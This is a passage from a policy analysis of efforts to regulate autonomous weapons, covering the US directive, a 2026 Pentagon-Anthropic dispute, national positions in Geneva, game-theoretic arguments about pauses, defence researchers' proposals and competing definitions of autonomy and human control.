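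The best argument for the declaration is that it gives other countries American practice to copy. This could help a small country that is buying its first autonomous drones and may never have carried out a serious weapons review. The declaration does much less about the states that worry the United States most, since neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. American officials often imply that a treaty would be pointless without those two countries, but if so, the declaration is also pointless as a way of restraining rivals.

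### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon's preference for setting its own limits led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic was one of four companies to win contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked the companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

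Anthropic objected to the weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. Anthropic also said that the weapons needed safeguards that did not exist, and that the Pentagon had declined its offer of joint research on reliability. It added that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not delayed military use of its models. Amodei told an interviewer that the company was "not categorically against" such weapons, according to Fortune (2026).

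The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on military AI and that suppliers should not add their own. When Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, officials feared that the company might try to restrict other missions, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Trump's June order later turned this concern into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The official who described Directive 3000.09 to NOTUS also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

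Military officials threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force Anthropic to comply, DW reported. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two federal courts on 9 March.

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic have a good point. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a commander cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might withdraw. Amodei conceded that private companies cannot go on deciding such questions, and he wanted Congress to set the limits. But a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and refusing to sell it for a use the company considers unsafe is ordinary commercial caution. The Pentagon could have answered that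 the review under Directive 3000.09 would keep an unreliable model out of a weapon anyway, and Anthropic could have replied that a deputy secretary can waive that review.

The disagreement was also about a hypothetical use, as there was no public evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon had put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Neither side was asking for a treaty or a permanent ban. Anthropic's refusal was in effect a private moratorium on one use of its products, which would end when the company judged the technology ready.

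### Russia

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, so states need neither a new treaty nor a moratorium on development. According to Jurist, its delegation repeated this argument in November, raised procedural objections and cited an earlier Russian paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Klare writes that Russia's representative at the UN's June meeting on military AI was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures".

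Russia's legal argument against a special treaty has some merit, because an army that uses an autonomous drone indiscriminately is already breaking the law. A treaty would add something only if it banned attacks that would otherwise be lawful, and its supporters have to explain why those attacks should be illegal. In its Geneva papers, Russia has also argued that automation can make fewer mistakes than a human operator and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

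However, governments have banned particular weapons to which humanitarian law already applied. Russia and the United States, for example, both accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. The law's general rules also leave each army to decide how reliable a weapon must be, and Russia publishes nothing like Directive 3000.09 to show how its forces decide.

In arguing against a pause on development, Russia told the GGE in 2017 that the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons was a central problem for the discussion. That argument is hard to make after several years of drone warfare in Ukraine. Russia also worried that a rule might hamper civilian robotics and AI. That concern is still reasonable, and Heyns shared it.

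### Israel and India

Israel has argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons offer military advantages, that they may strike more precisely and spare civilians, and that existing law is adequate. The military advantages are easy to see for a small country that faces rocket and missile attacks and has few soldiers to spare. Israeli industry also built the Harpy, so a treaty could affect a product it already sells. The ICRC's version of a treaty would allow defence against rockets, so the need for that defence is a weak reason to oppose it. The need for weapons that search for launchers in towns is a much stronger reason, because the ICRC's limits on use near civilians would apply there.

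India considers a treaty premature because states do not yet agree on what it would regulate. Its diplomats have also warned that rules should not widen the technology gap between countries. India never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them, and it does not want a treaty on autonomous weapons to put it at a similar disadvantage.

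A ban on weapons that only rich countries can build would narrow the gap between the United States and China and countries that are still catching up. But a two-tier treaty that permits autonomous weapons after expensive testing could widen it, because the United States and China can afford the test ranges and the engineers. India could reasonably ask for technical help with testing in return for its support. Its rival Pakistan, by contrast, called for a ban in 2013 and was one of the 42 states that said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate.

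### The risk of pausing alone

All of these opponents can defend their positions by arguing that a state that stops while its rivals continue will fall behind. American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Suppose that countries A and B must each choose whether to build autonomous weapons or pause, without knowing what the other will do, and that both rank the four possible results the same way. Each would most like to be the only one with the weapons (4), then for both to pause (3), then for both to build (2), and would least like to pause while the other builds (1).

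| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A does better by building (4 instead of 3). If B builds, A still does better by building (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both build and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government is aggressive, and appeals to conscience won't solve it unless they change how a government ranks the results.

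A verified mutual pause can solve this problem, because a state that catches its rival cheating can start building too. If a pause is meant to last ten years and the table shows each country's gains per year, an honest country gets 30 in total. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for more than five years. Inspectors would only have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to recover.

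Mutual verification would fail to change the outcome in three situations:

- **A short lead is decisive.** If one hidden year of building is enough to win a war, catching the cheat in the second year is too late. This matters for software, which an army might develop secretly and install shortly before an attack.
- **A third country is outside the deal.** The United States and Russia might trust each other's pause and still build because of China.
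- **A government prefers the race.** If A expects to win, or wants the weapons for some other reason, it ranks "both build" above "both pause". Perfect inspection would then only confirm that its rival had stopped.

The last of these is probably the most important, and American statements on it conflict. The United States has said that competitors may compel it to build these weapons, which sounds like country A in the table, and such a country ought to be interested in a reliable mutual pause. But Trump's June order aims for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That goal concerns military AI as a whole, but a government that pursues it in autonomous weapons wants to be ahead of its rivals and has little interest in parity with them.

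The argument is a serious problem for Heyns's national moratoria, because each state was to stop without waiting for the others. A treaty can avoid the problem by taking effect only once particular rivals have joined. Ford would object that those rivals might join and cheat. He pointed out that Russia and Syria used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty with inspections. He predicted that bans "would work best where you needed them the least", because democracies would obey them while dictatorships built the weapons in secret.

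That danger is real, but the United States has accepted it before. Ford himself noted that the country observes the biological weapons treaty, which has no verification system. President Nixon had renounced those weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, when his advisers saw little military use for them. A country loses more by pausing alone when the weapon is more useful, and the Pentagon clearly expects autonomous weapons to be very useful.

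### China, Europe and Ukraine

China gives up little by conditionally supporting a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons. It defines the category so narrowly that it excludes any weapon somebody can still switch off, and no sensible army wants a weapon it cannot stop. This lets China side with the treaty's supporters while continuing its own programmes. Ford quotes Chinese defence officials who wanted their country to "capture the 'new commanding heights'" of the future battlefield through military AI. A more charitable reading is that a narrow ban is the only one that rival great powers could all accept, and that it would at least establish that some autonomous weapons are off limits.

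Britain, France and Germany all prefer to work within the CCW, but they disagree about how fast to go. France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017 and later supported the two-tier approach. France has ruled out weapons that act wholly beyond human control but keeps the option of partly autonomous ones. In September 2025 both countries joined the 42-state call for negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists 14 other NATO members among the 42.

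Britain did not join. Its ministers said they were working constructively on the GGE's text, and the government has long considered existing law sufficient. Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty, blames the "knee-jerk anxiety" of British officials. That may be unfair, since Britain works closely with the American military and has an interest in keeping the United States in the talks. But the campaigners are right that Britain's position is awkward, because it helped lead a joint statement in May 2025 calling Geneva the best chance of progress, and four months later it would not say that the Geneva text was ready to negotiate.

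The countries that fear a Russian attack are the hardest to persuade. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, and none of them joined the call for negotiations the next year. Ukraine has an immediate use for these weapons, because Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack by itself is still useful afterwards. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it might want such weapons even if Russia gave them up.

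The landmine treaty bound several of Russia's neighbours but not Russia, which never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all moved to leave it because they thought they might need mines to defend their borders. Finland still joined the call that year to negotiate on autonomous weapons, as did Norway, which also borders Russia. Both governments evidently thought they could help write rules for these weapons without weakening their defences.

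## What defence researchers object to and propose instead

Lawyers, roboticists and defence analysts have made more careful versions of these governments' objections, and most also propose alternatives to a ban. Several have military ties. Matthew Waxman held senior posts at the State and Defense departments, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher taught at the US Naval War College, the US Army helped fund Ronald Arkin's research, and Paul Scharre led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. But they don't all share the Pentagon's view, and Arkin has supported a moratorium.

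### Autonomy that arrives by degrees

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman argued that no clear line separates automated weapons from autonomous ones. They imagined a small armed robot scouting ahead of infantry in a town. The first version points out a threat and a soldier decides whether to fire. The second fires unless the soldier vetoes it. The third asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. No single upgrade makes the robot autonomous, and the soldier's influence depends on training and reaction time as well as the robot's design. Anderson and Waxman concluded that states would never agree on what a ban covered. A few weeks later, in Lawfare, they said a moratorium would fail for the same reason.

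Supporters of a treaty reply that a definition need not separate good weapons from bad ones. In a 2017 UNODA essay collection, Neil Davison of the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and said the definition did not prejudge which of these weapons were lawful. Under this definition, the treaty would cover both later versions of the robot, and negotiators would argue about how much human control each one needs.

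This raises the same difficulty, because control also comes in degrees. But the national rules that Anderson and Waxman prefer have this problem too. Officials applying Directive 3000.09 must decide whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, and nobody treats that as a reason to scrap the directive.

### Who would join and who would cheat

Anderson and Waxman also predicted that a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested in these weapons, and that the actors whose conduct is most worrying would break it. This prediction rests on the engineering observation that "Autonomous and unlawful is easy". A government that does not care about bystanders can build a gun that fires at whoever is shooting but cannot detect civilians. It is far harder to build a weapon that could fight lawfully in the same street. A pause would therefore restrain careful armies more than careless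 ones, and the careful armies might need faster automated defences against what the careless ones had built.

Campaigners answer that stigma affects even states outside a treaty, and FLI cites landmines as an example. They could also argue that if the worst versions are the easiest to make and sell, governments have more reason to agree early on what nobody may sell. Anderson and Waxman partly agree, since they want international norms to make it politically harder to sell unlawful weapons.

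They proposed building those norms gradually. The United States would review the legality of its weapons from the earliest design stage, explain its principles publicly and persuade others to adopt them. Early weapons could follow strict rules, such as never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target. Binding law might come later, once the technology had settled. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, similarly proposed in 2016 that the United States lead the writing of a manual on how the law of war applies to these weapons.

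Anderson and Waxman warned that their plan would require American officials to resist the instinct to "hunker down behind secrecy". Thirteen years later, Directive 3000.09 and the American political declaration have put part of the plan into practice, but the Pentagon will not discuss individual reviews, and Russia and China have stayed out of the declaration. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a 2026 commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says Washington and Beijing are both abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. Voluntary norms have therefore had the same trouble with rivals that Anderson and Waxman predicted for a treaty.

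### Whether existing law forbids the weapons

Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, saying that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to comply with humanitarian law. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied in *Out of the Loop* that this confuses an illegal weapon with an illegal use of a weapon. Schmitt had illustrated the difference in an earlier essay. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it breaks the law. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops.

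Autonomy does not automatically make a weapon indiscriminate or a cause of unnecessary suffering, the two faults that make a weapon unlawful in itself. A machine with reliable targeting data can aim, and its shells cause the same wounds as shells fired by a person. Some autonomous weapons would be unlawful everywhere, and others would be lawful against a submarine but not in a crowded town. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore called an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They also considered a ban premature, because no such weapon had "left the drawing board", and thought it irresponsible to give up a technology before anyone understood it.

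Their legal distinction is sound, but it rebuts only the claim that the weapons are already illegal. Governments write treaties to forbid things that are still lawful, and the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be new law of this kind. The argument about timing is much weaker now than when it was made. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones in 2024 that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

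Davison adds that existing law may limit autonomy more than it first appears to, because it places duties on commanders, who may be unable to judge an attack in advance if the weapon searches a wide area for a long time. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the law would severely restrict some of these weapons. The remaining dispute is whether each state should work out the limits in its own weapons reviews or whether states should write them down together.

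The two camps also disagree about blame. Anderson and Waxman think critics care too much about having an individual to prosecute. In their view, the law of war works mainly by holding a whole side responsible for how it plans and fights, and it would be a mistake to give up a weapon that spared civilians just because nobody could be tried for its errors. Davison agrees that the state would be responsible, and that a commander who recklessly used an unpredictable weapon could face criminal charges. But prosecutors could find it hard to convict a programmer who knew nothing of the battle in which the weapon went wrong, or a commander who didn't intend the result. How much this matters depends on whether the weapons do spare civilians, the claim Arkin set out to defend.

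### Machines instead of frightened soldiers

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, published in 2013, reasoned as follows:

1. Soldiers have always killed civilians, out of revenge, fear, poor training or misread orders. About 150 years of humanitarian law have not stopped them.
2. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger, and it may come to have better sensors than a person and combine information faster.
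3. The robot need not be perfect or have a full human conscience. It only has to obey the law better than soldiers do in a narrow task.
4. If it does, it will save civilian lives, and armies may have a moral duty to use it.

One of his examples is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, perhaps partly because people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. Engineers could design a machine to avoid this.

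Arkin's "ethical governor" shows how a robot might follow the law. Before any attack, the software checks that the attack would break none of the prohibitions taken from humanitarian law and the army's rules of engagement, and that a human commander has given an order that requires it. The robot may fire only if both checks pass. Arkin tested a prototype in simulation, and in his essay for UNODA he estimated that such technology was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield.

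In the same collection, the robotics researcher Karolina Zawieska objected that people who argue for ethical robots because humans commit crimes have given up on human morality. She also thought that weapons expected to cause fewer deaths would make war more acceptable to those who start it. The ICRC argued in 2026 that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning against trusting technology to make armies more humane, but nobody has built Arkin's robot, so these conflicts can't show how it would perform.

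A harder problem for Arkin is that a robot controlled by a person at a safe distance would be just as expendable as an autonomous one, so it could also wait before firing. Much of the benefit he describes comes from taking soldiers out of danger, and they could still make the decision to fire. Arkin can reply that drone crews have also killed civilians by mistake, and that an enemy can jam the link. But an autonomous weapon would then have to outperform a drone operator with time to look at a screen, which is a higher standard than outperforming a frightened young soldier in combat. Arkin would also welcome software that advises soldiers on the law, which might prevent some of the same deaths.

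Arkin (2015) thought that robots might one day save civilians, but that careless deployment before then could make abuses worse. He therefore wanted a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and researchers had established whether the humanitarian benefits were real. He would not oppose a ban if the research found no such benefits, but thought that an immediate ban would end the research before anyone knew. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he said that campaigners would do better to ask for a moratorium, although he found even that hard to imagine.

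In 2015 Arkin called for a pause on development as well as deployment, but also for a "robust research agenda". Like Heyns, he left it unclear where research stops and development begins. He has also said that a ban looks unenforceable, without explaining why a moratorium would be easier to enforce.

### What successful arms control needs

Scharre is more worried about these weapons than Anderson, Waxman or Arkin. He fears a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other too fast for people to stop the fighting. Yet he also doubts that a general ban would last. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for CNAS, compared attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present. They dismissed a ban on all military AI as being like a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. For narrower agreements,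 they found that several conditions matter:

- **Military value against horror.** States weigh a weapon's usefulness against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Usefulness counts most.
- **A clear line.** Everyone must recognise a violation. Complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others.
- **The ability to comply.** Armed forces must be able to obey the rule in a real war.
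- **The ability to check.** Formal inspections are not always necessary, but states need some way to see whether rivals are complying.
- **Few essential participants.** An agreement is easier when only a handful of states can make the weapon.

They add that rules for weapons that don't yet exist work better when based on a weapon's intended purpose, since technical details change. They also found that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on its success. States at war hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

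Autonomous weapons do poorly on most of these conditions. Armies expect them to be very useful, the software that makes them autonomous is invisible from outside, and many countries can build them. The experts in Geneva have also decided against a definition based on purpose.

Campaigners can still find support in the study. "No autonomous weapons that target people" is a clear line, and it would completely ban one kind of weapon. The ICRC's second tier would set limits on duration, area and surroundings, and Scharre and Lamberth found rules of that type least likely to survive a war. On their evidence, the ban is not utopian and the second tier is not a safe compromise. The threat to the ban is the military value of the weapons it would cover.

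### Rules narrower than a general ban

Scharre said in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that the important question is where the United States, Russia and China could agree. This is a different starting point from the ICRC's, which asks what soldiers and civilians need protection from. Scharre and Lamberth discuss four kinds of narrower rule:

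- **Small armed drones.** If states fear swarms that hunt people, they could prohibit all small armed drones, including those that people fly. Other states can see a drone's size but not its software.
- **Nuclear command.** States could restrict the role of AI in commanding nuclear weapons. A rival probably could not observe whether they kept the promise.
- **Behaviour near rival forces.** Autonomous warships could follow agreed rules when they approach other ships, and armed systems could give a recognised signal before they escalate. Each navy could write its own software as long as the ships behaved as agreed.
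- **Computer chips.** Governments could control specialised chips, or very large computing facilities, if a forbidden capability depended on them.

Scharre also helped to write the 2019 proposal for a temporary moratorium on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The rule on small drones would have been difficult in 2022 and is close to hopeless now. Both armies in Ukraine depend on these drones and, by the study's first condition, will not give them up. Chip controls look equally weak against cheap drones that need little computing power. The rules on behaviour are much more promising, because each navy gains if the other's unmanned ships are predictable, and each can observe whether they are. But a software update could change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, so the agreement would require continued observation.

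### Between a treaty and nothing

Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued in 2026 that diplomats have trapped themselves in a "ban or bust" debate. His research with a colleague found that governments disagree about how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to seek everything in one negotiation or proceed in steps. Those who prefer steps think a political declaration or guidance on existing law can change behaviour and prepare the ground for a treaty. Blanchard says more openness about these disagreements could reveal hidden agreement, but it could also show that states are further apart than they seem.

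Some of the policymakers he describes fear that a modest agreement would use up the political will for a serious one. They have some reason to worry, because the 11 guiding principles of 2019 have not led to a binding rule in seven years. The November 2026 decision suits those who prefer to proceed in steps, since it lets states draft the content before they settle its legal form. It keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, but also gives them two more years to weaken the text.

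Researchers draw opposite lessons from the same wars. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues for moving people back from the fighting, first to remote controls and eventually to supervising machines. Its example is an F-15E fighter shot down over Iran in April 2026. The rescue of two crew members involved 155 aircraft. GIGA (2026), a paper from a German research institute, says that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities, and that the lack of binding law is dangerous. But it also says that traditional arms control is obsolete for a technology with so many civilian uses, a view close to that of a treaty's opponents.

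The war in Ukraine seems to have made people more certain of what they already thought. Scharre's view has perhaps changed the most, but only in that he sees regulation as more urgent. According to CNAS (2024), he took the Ukrainian company Saker's autonomous drone as evidence that the chance to regulate was "closing fast", but still considered a wholesale ban unrealistic.

### How far the narrower rules differ from a two-tier treaty

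A 2017 commentary in The Cipher Brief suggested that the choice between a ban and regulation might be partly "a semantic difference", because campaigners would probably claim victory if states outlawed some forms of autonomy. Campaigners have since adopted the two-tier approach, and the two sides' positions now overlap more.

| Narrower rule | Suggested by | Place in the ICRC's two-tier treaty |
|---|---|---|
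| Early use mainly against machines, or where there are few civilians | Anderson and Waxman | Included, with stricter limits |
| Narrow missions, with a human override | Arkin | Override included, but some of his missions banned |
| Pause on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | The 2019 proposal | Included as a permanent ban |
| No small armed drones | Scharre and Lamberth | Absent, and would also cover piloted drones |
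| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Scharre and Lamberth | Absent |
| Agreed behaviour near rival forces | Scharre and Lamberth | Absent |

The two sides want much the same thing for weapons aimed at tanks, ships and missiles. Anderson and Waxman expected responsible armies to begin with machines fighting machines, away from civilians, and the ICRC would require roughly that. The two sides differ over whether this should be each army's policy or a legal duty. If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status hardly affects compliance, both sides are spending too much effort on that question. But the United States and Russia are determined to avoid a treaty, which suggests they expect to lose something by it.

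The main disagreement is about weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed ban would rule out missions that Arkin suggests, such as clearing rooms and countering snipers, however well the robot performed. Defence researchers are also divided over these weapons. Scharre and Arkin both signed a proposal to pause them, but Arkin hopes they will eventually prove their worth.

Scharre and Lamberth go further than the treaty's supporters on escalation. The clauses the ICRC has proposed include no rules for encounters between two autonomous fleets in a disputed strait. The United States and China could write such rules without the GGE's permission, and could start before it finishes in 2028.

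## Can prohibited weapons be told apart from permitted ones?

A two-tier treaty has to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons, and the autonomous weapons it prohibits from those it only restricts. Anderson and Waxman doubted in 2013 that states could agree even on what counts as autonomous. The GGE agreed on a description by consensus in September 2026, but the ICRC, the United States and China each have their own, and the same weapon can be autonomous under one description and not under another.

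### Four definitions and the words they depend on

The ICRC's definition covers weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, so which weapons it includes depends largely on what "select" means. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the word has no settled meaning. An operator who sends a weapon to look for a certain type of enemy vehicle has chosen a category, and the weapon then finds a particular vehicle in that category. Either step could count as selecting a target. In 2015 the ICRC used the word broadly, to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Britain used it narrowly in 2018, when it suggested that the Phalanx naval gun, one of the most familiar automatic weapons, can detect targets within limits people have set but cannot select them by its own reasoning, which would mean that Phalanx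 is not autonomous.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers any that can select and engage targets "without further intervention" by an operator, even if the operator could still stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so to classify a weapon, officials have to ask what its operator decided before launch.

China gave the GGE a much narrower definition in 2018. It listed five features: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, attacks regardless of circumstances, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five, so the definition excludes any weapon that a person can switch off after it starts.

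In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) criticise definitions that settle the argument in advance. If a weapon must keep learning in the field to count as autonomous, no army could test it properly, so every autonomous weapon would be unlawful by definition. This criticism fits China's definition well. Lundgren and Wood also object to definitions that let a government deny having the weapons. In 2017 Britain defined autonomous systems as ones "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the definition.

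The GGE's final wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The main definition in the December draft did not mention loss of life. South Korea had asked for something like this phrase, while Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to drop the word "lethal" because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic. According to the UN transcript, the chair took the phrase to require only that a system be capable of causing loss of life, so in practice it excludes very little. A weapon that could kill someone still counts when it destroys an empty truck. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

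The word "and" may exclude more weapons from the definition. Under a November 2024 draft, a weapon had to "identify and/or select" its target, but now it must do both. Each function on the list gives governments another ground for claiming that a weapon is not autonomous, since they can argue that a person performed that function. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, says the chair added a paragraph to address this concern when he restored "identify". Under that paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only set the parameters of the target.

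### Five weapons under the four definitions

The Phalanx, a ship's gun that searches for, tracks and fires at missiles by itself, is autonomous under the ICRC's and the United States' definitions. The GGE's wording also covers it, since it can shoot down aircraft with people in them. Nobody proposes to prohibit it. US Directive 3000.09 exempts it from senior approval because sailors supervise it and it defends a ship against objects. It falls outside China's definition because the sailors can turn it off.

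The Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. It compares the signals it detects with a library of hostile radars and attacks any that match, so its operator chooses the category of target but not the particular radar. Sari contrasts it with an anti-radiation missile, which also follows radar signals but which a pilot can fire at one known radar. The ICRC would permit the Harpy within limits, including supervision by someone who can intervene.

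Some drones can lock on to a target in their last seconds of flight. The pilot picks out a tank on the screen, and the software follows it if jamming cuts the link. Because a person selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition and falls outside the other three. But if the tank goes behind a building and the drone locks on to a similar one coming out, the software has chosen the target. Panama explained in the UN transcript that Brazil wanted the GGE's exception to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. That wording would have made this case easier to judge.

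**A drone that finds people by their appearance** might look for a uniform or a rifle. The ICRC would prohibit it outright. The United States would require senior approval before development and again before fielding. The GGE text restricts it, and prohibits it only if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects or if the drone cannot otherwise comply with IHL.

A program may suggest targets to a person, who approves each one within seconds, and another weapon then carries out the attack. None of the four definitions covers the program, because a human has intervened.

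| Weapon | ICRC proposal | US directive | China's proposed ban | GGE text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Restricted | Restricted, but exempt from senior approval | Untouched | Restricted |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Restricted | Restricted: senior approval | Untouched | Restricted |
| Drone locking on to a human-chosen target | Untouched | Semi-autonomous: no senior approval | Untouched | Untouched |
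| Drone that finds people by appearance | Prohibited | Restricted: senior approval | Untouched if someone can stop it | Restricted, unless it cannot comply with IHL |
| Program whose suggestions a person approves | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

"Untouched" here means only that no special rule applies, since the ordinary laws of war cover all five.

The parties other than China disagree less about definitions than their years of argument suggest. The ICRC, the United States and the GGE would all treat the first, second and fourth weapons in the table as autonomous. They disagree about what to do with the drone that finds people, and a better definition of autonomy would not settle that disagreement.

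### When software changes the category

The same drone could belong in two rows of the table, because with one program it follows the tank its pilot chose and with another it searches a village for men with rifles. Frank Sauer wrote for the Arms Control Association in 2016 that full autonomy would eventually come down to "merely flipping a software switch". Sari notes that a change of settings alone can make a homing missile start to select targets, if the crew lets it attack any target of a certain class within a search area instead of one they expect it to find.

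Lundgren and Wood therefore prefer to describe which functions are autonomous. Military planners divide an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and software can take over any of these steps. A machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises fewer problems than one that finds the target for a person to track.

This makes a rule about categories of weapon hard to write. Soldiers can count landmines and destroy them, but a state with 10,000 camera drones could turn them into a different kind of weapon by installing a program, and outsiders would struggle to detect the change. The GGE's phrase "is capable of" does not solve the problem, because it is ambiguous. If it refers to the software installed now, a state can keep its drones outside the rules until just before a war. If it refers to any software the drone could run, the rules might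 cover nearly every armed drone with a decent camera and processor.

The GGE's exception for human-chosen targets makes a weapon's status depend on how soldiers use it. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself meets the definition only on missions where the crew does not pick the target. Lundgren and Wood criticise another definition for a similar fault, arguing that the purpose of a mission should not change what a weapon is. Classifying weapons by their use does little harm in a text that mainly governs use, but it would make a ban on production or stockpiling hard to apply, since nobody could say which of the drones in a warehouse were illegal.

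### Rules on the weapon, its use or its target

A rule on the weapon itself can take effect before any war, by stopping a company from building the weapon or a government from exporting it. But the rule needs to define the weapon in a way that no one can evade with a software update.

A rule on use avoids that difficulty. If an army may release a weapon only for 20 minutes over open sea, it hardly matters whether engineers call the weapon automatic or autonomous. However, the army can still build and store as many of these weapons as it likes, and a commander under pressure can extend the 20 minutes to two hours. Scharre and Lamberth found this weakness in such rules.

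A rule on the kind of target has some of the advantages of both. An autonomous weapon needs a description of what to attack, and a state's own reviewers can examine it before the weapon enters service. Even if the description is hidden inside a neural network, testers can show the weapon people and vehicles and record which ones it tries to attack. Lundgren and Wood also see good reasons to treat people and vehicles separately. Machines generally identify vehicles more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant.

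Some weapons would still be hard to classify. A drone built to target motorcycles is officially aimed at an object, but it will nearly always kill the rider. Two of the ICRC's proposed rules might apply. The first bans any target profile that "otherwise represents" a person, which a motorcycle arguably does. If lawyers rejected that argument, the second rule, which limits targets to objects that are military by nature, would still rule the drone out, because most motorcycles are civilian. The GGE text contains neither rule, so under it the drone would face only the general restrictions.

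The kind of target is the best basis for a prohibition, mainly because it is a factual matter that engineers can test. Limits on use are better suited to the weapons that are not prohibited. This approach is close to the ICRC's proposal and would not require negotiators to decide exactly how much autonomy is too much.

### Meaningful human control as a legal test

Many campaigners would rather base the prohibition on human control. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" at the end of 2013, and within three years Sauer described its repetition in Geneva as "almost mantra-like". The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a person mindlessly pushes a button whenever a computer prompts them. It is also stricter than the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" judgement, since officials might decide that in some situations the appropriate amount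 is none.

Most accounts of such control include four components, and some are much easier to test than others:

- **Knowledge of the target.** The operator has enough information about what the weapon will attack. Investigators could check what was on the screen, but not easily whether the operator took it in.
- **Understanding of the weapon.** Stop Killer Robots (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" a key part of control. The December draft recommended training, written guidance and interfaces that people can understand. An army can examine its operators on this, much as it examines pilots.
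- **Limits on the attack.** Limits on time, area and the number of strikes are the easiest to write as numbers, but the December draft set no values.
- **A real chance to stop it.** The operator needs a working link, enough time and a reason to doubt the machine. Engineers can measure the link and the time.

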